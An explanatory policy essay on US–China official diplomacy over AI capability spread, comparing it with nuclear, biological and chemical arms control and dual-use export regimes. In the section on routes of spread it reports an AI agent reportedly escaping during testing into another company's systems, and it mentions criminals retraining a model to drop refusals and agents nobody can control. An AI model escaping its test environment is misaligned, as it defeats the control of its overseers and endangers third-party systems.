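# Track 1 diplomacy and AI: can leading governments negotiate limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities?

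## Official diplomacy and the ways AI capabilities spread

Track 1 diplomacy is official negotiation between governments, conducted by presidents, ministers and diplomats who can commit their states to an agreement. Governments have used it for decades to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and since 2023 they have also used it for artificial intelligence. The United States and China, the leaders in AI, held one official meeting on the technology in May 2024 and agreed in 2026 to resume talks. Dangerous AI capabilities include the ability to break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Whether official talks can keep such capabilities from spreading depends on what the talks can produce and how capabilities pass from one holder to another.

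### The three tracks

The numbering dates from 1981, when Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, distinguished official "track one" talks from unofficial "track two" talks. Unofficial talks are older than the name, and the journalist Scott Malcomson traces them to the tensest years of the Cold War. In track 2 talks, scholars, scientists, retired diplomats and company staff from each side meet in private, without serving officials. Track 1.5 talks include both such experts and serving officials, who speak for themselves and not for their governments.

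*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, explains that neither track 1.5 nor track 2 talks carry official weight. Much of their usefulness comes from that. An official at a track 1.5 meeting can suggest an idea and hear the other side's reaction before any ministry has to take responsibility for it. The talks can also continue when official ones have broken down. Sometimes they become official negotiations, as when track 2 talks between Israel and the Palestinians moved to track 1 and produced the Oslo Accords of 1993.

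American and Chinese experts have held track 2 talks on AI for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Scientists from both countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Beijing statement drew "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, told Hass (2026), in *From Geneva*, that governments keep "total deniability" about what such meetings produce. They can adopt an idea or reject it. Despite its title, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations'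 *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) binds neither government.

### What only governments can do

Committing a state is the plainest case. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty by virtue of the office, while most other negotiators need a document of authority, known as "full powers". If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Once a treaty is in force the state must perform it in good faith and cannot plead its own domestic law as an excuse. (The United States signed the convention and never ratified it, but treats many of its provisions as customary law.)

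A binding agreement can also oblige a government to change its law, but the change isn't automatic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, some treaty provisions bind the United States internationally but can't be enforced in American courts until Congress passes a statute.

Another reason to involve officials is that some of the relevant information is classified. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of how well new models can attack computer systems. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber offence and defence. The US government could decide to share the threshold with China, but an American professor who knew it could not lawfully pass it to a Chinese colleague.

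Only a government can admit foreign inspectors. The United States noted in a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that privileges and immunities for personnel on another state's territory generally need a legally binding text to have any force. Inspectors sent to a data centre would presumably want that protection, so a non-binding agreement may not be enough to send them.

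AI complicates this because private companies build the models. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Agencies with real power over national security know less about the models. Beijing also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. An official may therefore be able to commit the state to an agreement without being able to tell whether a domestic company is complying with it.

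### What talks can produce

Official talks can produce anything from a hotline to a treaty with penalties. Most of the outcomes that governments and analysts now discuss for AI fall into six types, listed below from least to most constraining.

The lightest commitment is a communication channel, where each side names a contact point and keeps the line open. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set one up for "AI-related incidents", according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* gives the White House version, which is nearly the same. A channel obliges a state to be reachable, but a duty to report particular incidents would require a further promise.

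With parallel statements, each government publishes its own account, or readout, of what the two sides accepted. Each government is responsible only for its own words, and the accounts can differ. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that both had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon. Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Beijing, in turn, presented the new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but a month later Washington had still issued no matching statement.

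An exchange of practices requires more, since each side has to share a warning about a new threat or a method for detecting a dangerous ability in a model. Neither has to adopt the other's rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy institute in Washington, favours this approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". It argues that, for now, getting each country to build AI more safely matters far more than getting both to do the same things. But a good test for a dangerous ability also reveals something about that ability to the other side, which limits how much either will share.

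When both governments publicly promise the same conduct, they make mutual political commitments, which are not legally binding. An American president can make them without asking Congress, whereas a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. US drafters mark the difference by keeping "shall" and "agree" out of non-binding texts, so a headline saying that two governments "agreed" is poor evidence of a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that such commitments still create moral and political incentives to comply, and that they can serve as drafts for binding agreements later. Presidents Biden and Xi made a commitment of this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides have no agreed way to check compliance with it.

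Under a verified limit, a state must stay under a number or refrain from an activity, and must also let the other side check that it does. The START treaties on American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arsenals provided for this through on-site inspections, data exchanges, and a promise by both sides not to interfere with each other's monitoring, which relied mainly on satellites (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No higher authority could enforce the treaties. When Russia halted inspections in 2022, the United States could protest and, later, revoke the visas of Russian inspectors.

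The strongest kind of agreement is a treaty with enforcement, under which an outside body judges compliance and a breach has consequences. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, report to its board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force. Iran went through the first stages of this process after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. The process would be hard to use against the United States or China, since each holds a veto in the Council.

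A formal treaty doesn't always constrain states more than a less formal agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention is a full treaty, but it has no formal inspection process, and as Wasil and colleagues recount, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. A modest limit with inspectors may be a bigger obstacle to a state intent on cheating than a total ban without them.

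Analysts disagree about how far up this order the US–China talks should aim. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The commentary in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk like an arms control negotiation.

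### Five routes for one capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training produces its weights, the very long list of numbers that determines how it responds. The weights are stored as a computer file, which fits on a few ordinary disk drives even for a very large model. Training requires enormous computing power (compute), with thousands of specialised chips running in data centres for weeks or months. Running a trained model takes far less, so anyone who obtains the file can use the model without repeating the training. Copying the file also leaves the original intact, whereas a country that gives away uranium has less of it, and inspectors can weigh what remains.

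Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The nearest real case is Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic in April 2026. Defenders want such a model as much as attackers do, because it can help software makers repair flaws before intruders use them. Delaying attackers' access is therefore useful even where it can't be prevented, since each month of delay gives defenders more time for repairs. After Mythos appeared, for example, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks on patching their systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

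Open release would spread the flaw-finder most widely, because anyone could download the weights. The developer can decide against release, and its government can forbid it beforehand, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A criminal gang could download the model, briefly retrain it to stop refusing to attack hospitals, and run it on rented servers that the developer cannot monitor. Hospitals can also download it to defend themselves, which is the main argument for openness. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it.

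Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same access that open release would give everyone. An intruder can copy the file over the network, or an employee can carry it out. The main barrier is the developer's own security, with help from its government's counter-intelligence. The thief's government could also hold back its spies or prosecute its criminals. The developer cannot undo the theft and may never learn of it. A state that stole the flaw-finding model would probably keep it secret and use it for espionage, so the capability might spread no further, but a criminal gang might sell it.

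Through distillation, a rival can acquire much of a model's ability without breaking into the developer's systems. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The flaw-finding model is an attractive target because a computer can check whether a proposed attack program works and discard the failures before training begins. The developer can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and show less of the model's reasoning, and a government can sanction the firms involved, but none of these measures recovers answers already collected. Governments argue over distillation more than over any other route. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the AI talks with China, called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal". China's commerce ministry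 responded to his talk of sanctions by alleging double standards.

Paid access is the easiest route to close because the weights stay on the developer's machines. The company can check customers' identities, filter their requests and cut off anyone who misuses the flaw-finder, and its government can order it to do so. In mid-2026, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. But a shut-off cannot take back the flaws that a customer has already found. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* also argues that other countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese models if American ones can vanish overnight. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so shutting off paid access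 may push users towards models that a government can never shut off.

The last route is independent development, in which a company or state trains its own model on chips it buys or rents in someone else's data centre. The developer need not intend to build a weapon, because a model that gets better at writing software also gets better at attacking it. The states that make advanced chips can refuse to export them, and data-centre owners can vet their tenants, but a rule on shipping chips does not by itself cover customers who rent them from abroad. Denying chips also slows only the development of new models and does not affect those that already exist. The United States has wavered on chip exports. Bessent wants advanced chips kept away from other countries, yet around the time of the May summit the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful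 chip made by the American firm Nvidia.

In practice, the routes combine. A firm might distil the flaw-finder through paid accounts, train the copy on rented chips and then publish the weights, making it available to everyone. Washington has most of the say over American developers' security, access to their models and the best chips. Beijing decides whether Chinese developers may publish weights and what Chinese intelligence services try to steal. Each government therefore controls something the other would like restrained, which is the minimum a negotiation requires.

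### Spread to states and spread to everyone else

AI capabilities can spread to other states, which changes the balance between governments, or to non-state actors such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone individuals, which changes how much harm people outside government can do. Growth of capability within the leading states is a separate matter. A limit on spread would leave those states free to keep building more capable AI, even though what they build determines what can spread a few months later.

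The United States and China are at odds over the spread of capabilities between states. Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and that he did not think there would be talks at all if China were ahead. Chinese officials have little reason to sign a deal that stops capabilities spreading from the United States to China, since it would keep China behind. Nor do American officials have much reason to give up their lead in exchange for promises.

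Misuse by non-state actors, such as a gang that empties banks with the flaw-finder, gives neither government an advantage over the other. Such groups are also harder to deter than a state, which has territory and a government to answer for it. Xiao and colleagues also worry that small groups could gain abilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. A government under an AI-driven attack may have little time to work out whether criminals, a malfunction or its rival caused it, and could blame the wrong one. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and Edelman, from the American side, also sees it as a shared fear.

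The shared interest is limited because the same routes serve both kinds of recipient. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would keep them from criminals, but it would also deprive Chinese companies of a way to win users abroad. Chip controls that hamper a Chinese laboratory do little to stop a gang from running a model it has already downloaded. Washington and Beijing also both want models that find software flaws so their own intelligence services can use them for hacking, and neither will readily explain to the other how its best one works.

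Biology is easier in this respect. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the most workable early subject because neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities, whereas software attacks are especially sensitive because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure. Xiao would start with both subjects, and Bessent seems to agree. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, in September 2026 he listed cyber and biological proliferation by non-state actors, along with AI agents that nobody can control, among the threats that shared protocols should address.

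## From 1946: limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

When governments first negotiated over the spread of the atomic bomb, in 1946, only the United States had one. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, had judged in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought that after that, only an international agreement against secret research could keep the United States safe.

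### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It would have given an international body control of the world's uranium and of every plant that could make bomb material. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer had led during the war, describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation with Moscow rather than quick punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added swift penalties for violations.

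*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech Bernard Baruch gave on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from mining onwards, and license the rest. This would have made inspection much easier. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owner intends. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, any plant in other hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted immediate penalties that no Security Council veto could block.

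The talks broke down over the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only after the Authority was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments ban the bomb first and only afterwards consider how to make sure that everyone observed the ban, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. His plan gave governments three months after ratification to destroy their stocks, according to a US government chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. It also kept the veto.

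Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still held its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The UN commission adopted the American principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote didn't settle the matter, which then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

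A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a GovAI study of the period, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the loss of that support to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, put more weight on the Soviet view that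 the plan would make American nuclear dominance permanent.

### The non-proliferation bargain

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs, and officials expected many more countries to follow. President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The fear was reasonable, since a civilian nuclear programme takes a country most of the way to a bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1963 US intelligence estimate that called the plutonium route "a well-marked trail", hard to distinguish from peaceful work in its early stages.

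The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material. In return it gets a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology, help in developing it, and some assurance that its neighbours will not acquire nuclear weapons either.

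Inspectors check the promise not to build bombs, but the promise to disarm has no inspectors or timetable. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this imbalance ever since, though in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

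Washington and Moscow wrote most of the treaty's text together in the middle of the Cold War. Both already had the bomb, so neither lost anything by banning its spread, and each could expect the ban to bind the other's allies as well as its own. Moscow feared a West German bomb above all and objected to an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation. A treaty became possible once Washington dropped the plan. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees arms control more generally as a tool the two superpowers used to contain challenges to their joint dominance. According to Vaynman and Volpe, some historians stress that the superpowers coerced other states into joining, while others stress the concessions that shrewd smaller states obtained in return for signing.

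The smaller states bargained over inspection, among other things. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors to steal their nuclear industry's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the archives they examined that these officials feared for military secrets outside the nuclear programme. The officials also saw a benefit in inspection, because it could satisfy Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The United States and Britain responded to the worry about industrial secrets by offering to put civilian plants of their own under inspection.

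### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state has not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In the 1960s, spies and satellites could often locate a nuclear plant, but as an American official said in 1967, they could rarely tell what went on inside.

The state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that holds any. The agency divides the facilities into accounting areas, and the operators record the material that enters and leaves each one. From time to time they stop and count the stock. The material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110. If the count finds 107, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, either because someone took them or because the measurements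 were slightly off.

Inspectors then check the accounts. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation from a sample of them, and send small amounts of the material to laboratories for analysis. Between visits, cameras record the stores, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

How intensively inspectors check depends on two figures. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for waste. The detection time is how soon the agency aims to notice that such an amount is missing, and it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

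| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Accounting alone cannot show that no plutonium is missing from a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also has to rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

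In the system's first decades, the bigger gap was undeclared material. Iraq, an NPT member, admitted inspectors to its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces there for microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. Even so, safeguards can provide only a warning, and governments have to decide how to respond.

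### Suppliers, and how many states have the bomb

In 1974 India, which had stayed outside the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The following year the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards and to show particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, they extended their controls to a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and required buyers of nuclear goods to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

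The group has 48 member governments, decides by consensus and cannot punish anyone. In 2008, under US pressure, it exempted India from the condition that India's test had helped to inspire.

Export controls work poorly against stolen knowledge. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He helped Pakistan build a bomb, then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But his customers still had to make or buy thousands of precision metal parts, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some to Libya.

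Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The total is far below Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25, but the treaty and the suppliers are only part of the reason. American protection made a bomb less necessary for Japan and West Germany, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Making the material is also slow and expensive, which gives other states time to detect the work and object.

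### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, it has no inspections, but since 1987 its members have had to send one another yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, and a support unit of three full-time staff helps with the paperwork.

The secret Soviet programme, Biopreparat, began a year after the treaty opened for signature. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000. The programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The West learned its true scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992. The yearly reports had not revealed the programme because each state wrote its own.

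Members spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still hide significant weapons work in places it had no duty to declare. American officials also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. It is hard to meet both objections, because inspections thorough enough to find hidden work would put those secrets at greater risk. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. He adds that disputes over export controls and national biodefence work also helped defeat the draft.

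The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections even though chemistry is also a big civilian industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitor the destruction of stockpiles and make routine visits to chemical plants. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. A member that suspects another of a violation can also demand a challenge inspection, which can begin 12 hours after notification. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

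Governments could accept this partly because poison gas was only a minor part of their armed forces, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of their military power. Industry had more to lose. Vaynman and Volpe recount that chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Inspections have not ensured that members comply. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, but continued to use chemical weapons and obstructed investigators. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting and other rights in 2021, but Russia's veto protected Syria in the Security Council. Syria's violation was still publicly documented while it was happening, whereas Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for 16 years.

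### Why arms control is rare

Agreements like these are exceptions, even though rivals could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can often see how to attack it too. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state wouldn't dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

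They work this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ the chance that the watcher detects a round that fails (a success soon becomes obvious). Let k be the cost of trying, G the gain from becoming armed, and S the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour, which a cheat loses once caught. Leaving aside the discount for delay, the first state keeps its promise if

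(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the watcher must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 1 in 5, the watcher must detect at least seven-eighths. A capability that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

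Too much openness can also prevent a deal. As τ rises, the watcher learns more about the other state's forces and weak points, until it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is below that level. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

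Iraq faced weapons inspections after 1991. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, which US officials took as proof that it was hiding something. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. To prove that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security.

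Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, since battleships took years to build and could not be hidden. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would find out how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests, but Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley recounts. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind for which a ban needed inspectors.

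American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 with the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles, which by the early 1970s sat in hardened silos and no longer resembled civilian space rockets. A declassified American estimate from 1971 discusses those differences at length. Vaynman co-wrote both studies, and the two explanations are compatible. Governments can make limits easier to verify by improving sensors or by making prohibited technology easier to distinguish from permitted technology.

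Careful design can also limit what inspectors learn. When the two governments negotiated the removal of intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, Washington first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower checks, including a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Inspectors in the field measured neutron emissions to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

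*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, arguing that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such motives don't matter if monitoring is good enough to catch any cheating in time for the other side to respond.

The end of New START gives some support to both views. Washington and Moscow extended this treaty, the last of the START series, for five years in 2021. Its inspections had worked for most of a decade, so each side had evidently found being inspected tolerable. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. In the same speech he complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases and now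 wanted to inspect them. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, though neither could still use the treaty's verification measures to check. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in over 50 years.

### What carries over to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history, most often by calling for an "IAEA for AI". Hatz finds that most studies of this idea stress its limits. One difficulty is that safeguards are designed to detect missing material, and copying a model leaves nothing missing. Further copies are also free, whereas Khan's customers had to build every centrifuge.

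For this reason, several studies propose counting chips instead, as the closest thing AI has to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, who developed the idea, acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the publication of a trained model's weights, which could undermine controls on chips. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful. He concludes that checks on AI could become about as manageable as those governments have already carried out, provided that the checks focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods in time. Research on these methods has since become a field of its own.

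Civilian use is a deeper problem than the label "dual-use" suggests. Vaynman and Volpe explain that nuclear technology does little apart from generating power and making bombs, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's other strengths. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses look alike, such as cyber weapons and drones, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where the only agreement is the flawed Biological Weapons Convention. General-purpose AI appears to belong there, since one data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and spies on the same day.

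Companies also hold the technology now. Governments built the first bombs and owned the plants, so the officials who signed agreements controlled what they were promising to limit. Fujimoto and Benz note that private firms compete with one another over AI and may give little weight to national interests. The chemical convention's negotiators had to satisfy an industry that could lobby against them, which makes the convention a closer precedent for AI than the NPT.

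The politics of AI may differ from those of nuclear weapons even more than the technology does. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They see no such shared understanding over AI yet. Daley argues that if the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, whoever was ahead would have little reason to accept restraint. Chinese leaders would probably see a proposal that preserves today's American lead much as Soviet leaders saw Baruch's, while a limit aimed at criminals and terrorists is closer to the NPT bargain of 1968.

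Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that it gives people words for strategic problems, helps them avoid schemes that have failed before, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. That is a fair defence, but the review included only work that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it was unlikely to find many authors who thought the exercise pointless.

The comparison is least encouraging on timing. The NPT came 22 years after Baruch's speech, and four more countries tested nuclear weapons in between. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months.

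## From 1996: agreements on dual-use exports, cyber theft and autonomous weapons

Machine tools, chips and encryption software have millions of buyers, while uranium has few outside the nuclear industry. During the Cold War, the Western allies tried to keep the best of these dual-use products from communist countries through a committee called COCOM, in which any member could veto another's sale. COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Two years later, 33 governments, including Russia's, replaced it with a much looser arrangement.

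### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 member countries, which maintain two common lists, one of arms and one of dual-use goods and technology. Each member writes the lists into its own law, requires exporters to get a licence for anything on them, and decides alone whether to grant one. Members tell one another about sales they have refused. If a member approves the sale of a sensitive item that another refused in the previous three years, it is supposed to report this, but it does not have to ask first. The arrangement is not a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties.

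China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it has held talks with the members. Every member must agree to admit a newcomer, and members expect newcomers to run strict export controls and follow the rules of related groups. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but that year the group that restricts missile exports turned it down because of doubts about Chinese missile sales. A more obvious obstacle is that several Wassenaar members, above all the United States, use the control list to keep advanced technology out of Chinese weapons, and as a member China could block any addition to the list. Beijing regards such groups as a way for rich countries to hold others back, and in 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against restrictions on peaceful technology.

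In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers. European companies were selling such tools to governments that used them against dissidents. Researchers had found FinFisher, a tool from the Anglo-German firm Gamma, in emails to activists in Bahrain. Such a product has two parts, a program that hides on the victim's device and the system an operator uses to install and control it. The members put only the second part on the list, because victims unknowingly carry the first across borders.

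They also listed the technical knowledge needed to develop "intrusion software", which affected people who report security flaws so that they can be fixed. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a web browser often proves it by writing a short program that exploits it, then sends the program and a description of the flaw to the browser's maker. The same information could help someone break in. When the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015 to put the listing into American law, security companies realised that they might need a licence to send such a report abroad, or even to share it with their own foreign engineers. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The department abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other members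 to change the wording. In December 2017 the members exempted information that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the listing.

The listing restrained the trade a little. In 2016 Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's broad export licence, and the company then had to apply for a licence for each sale. But a licence requirement stops only the sales that the licensing government wants to stop, and Israel, which applies the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the following years.

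The lists also exclude software in the public domain, because a government can hardly license the export of something anyone can download. This gap matters more for AI, because if members added dangerous AI models to the lists, open-weight models would presumably remain exempt unless the members also rewrote that exemption.

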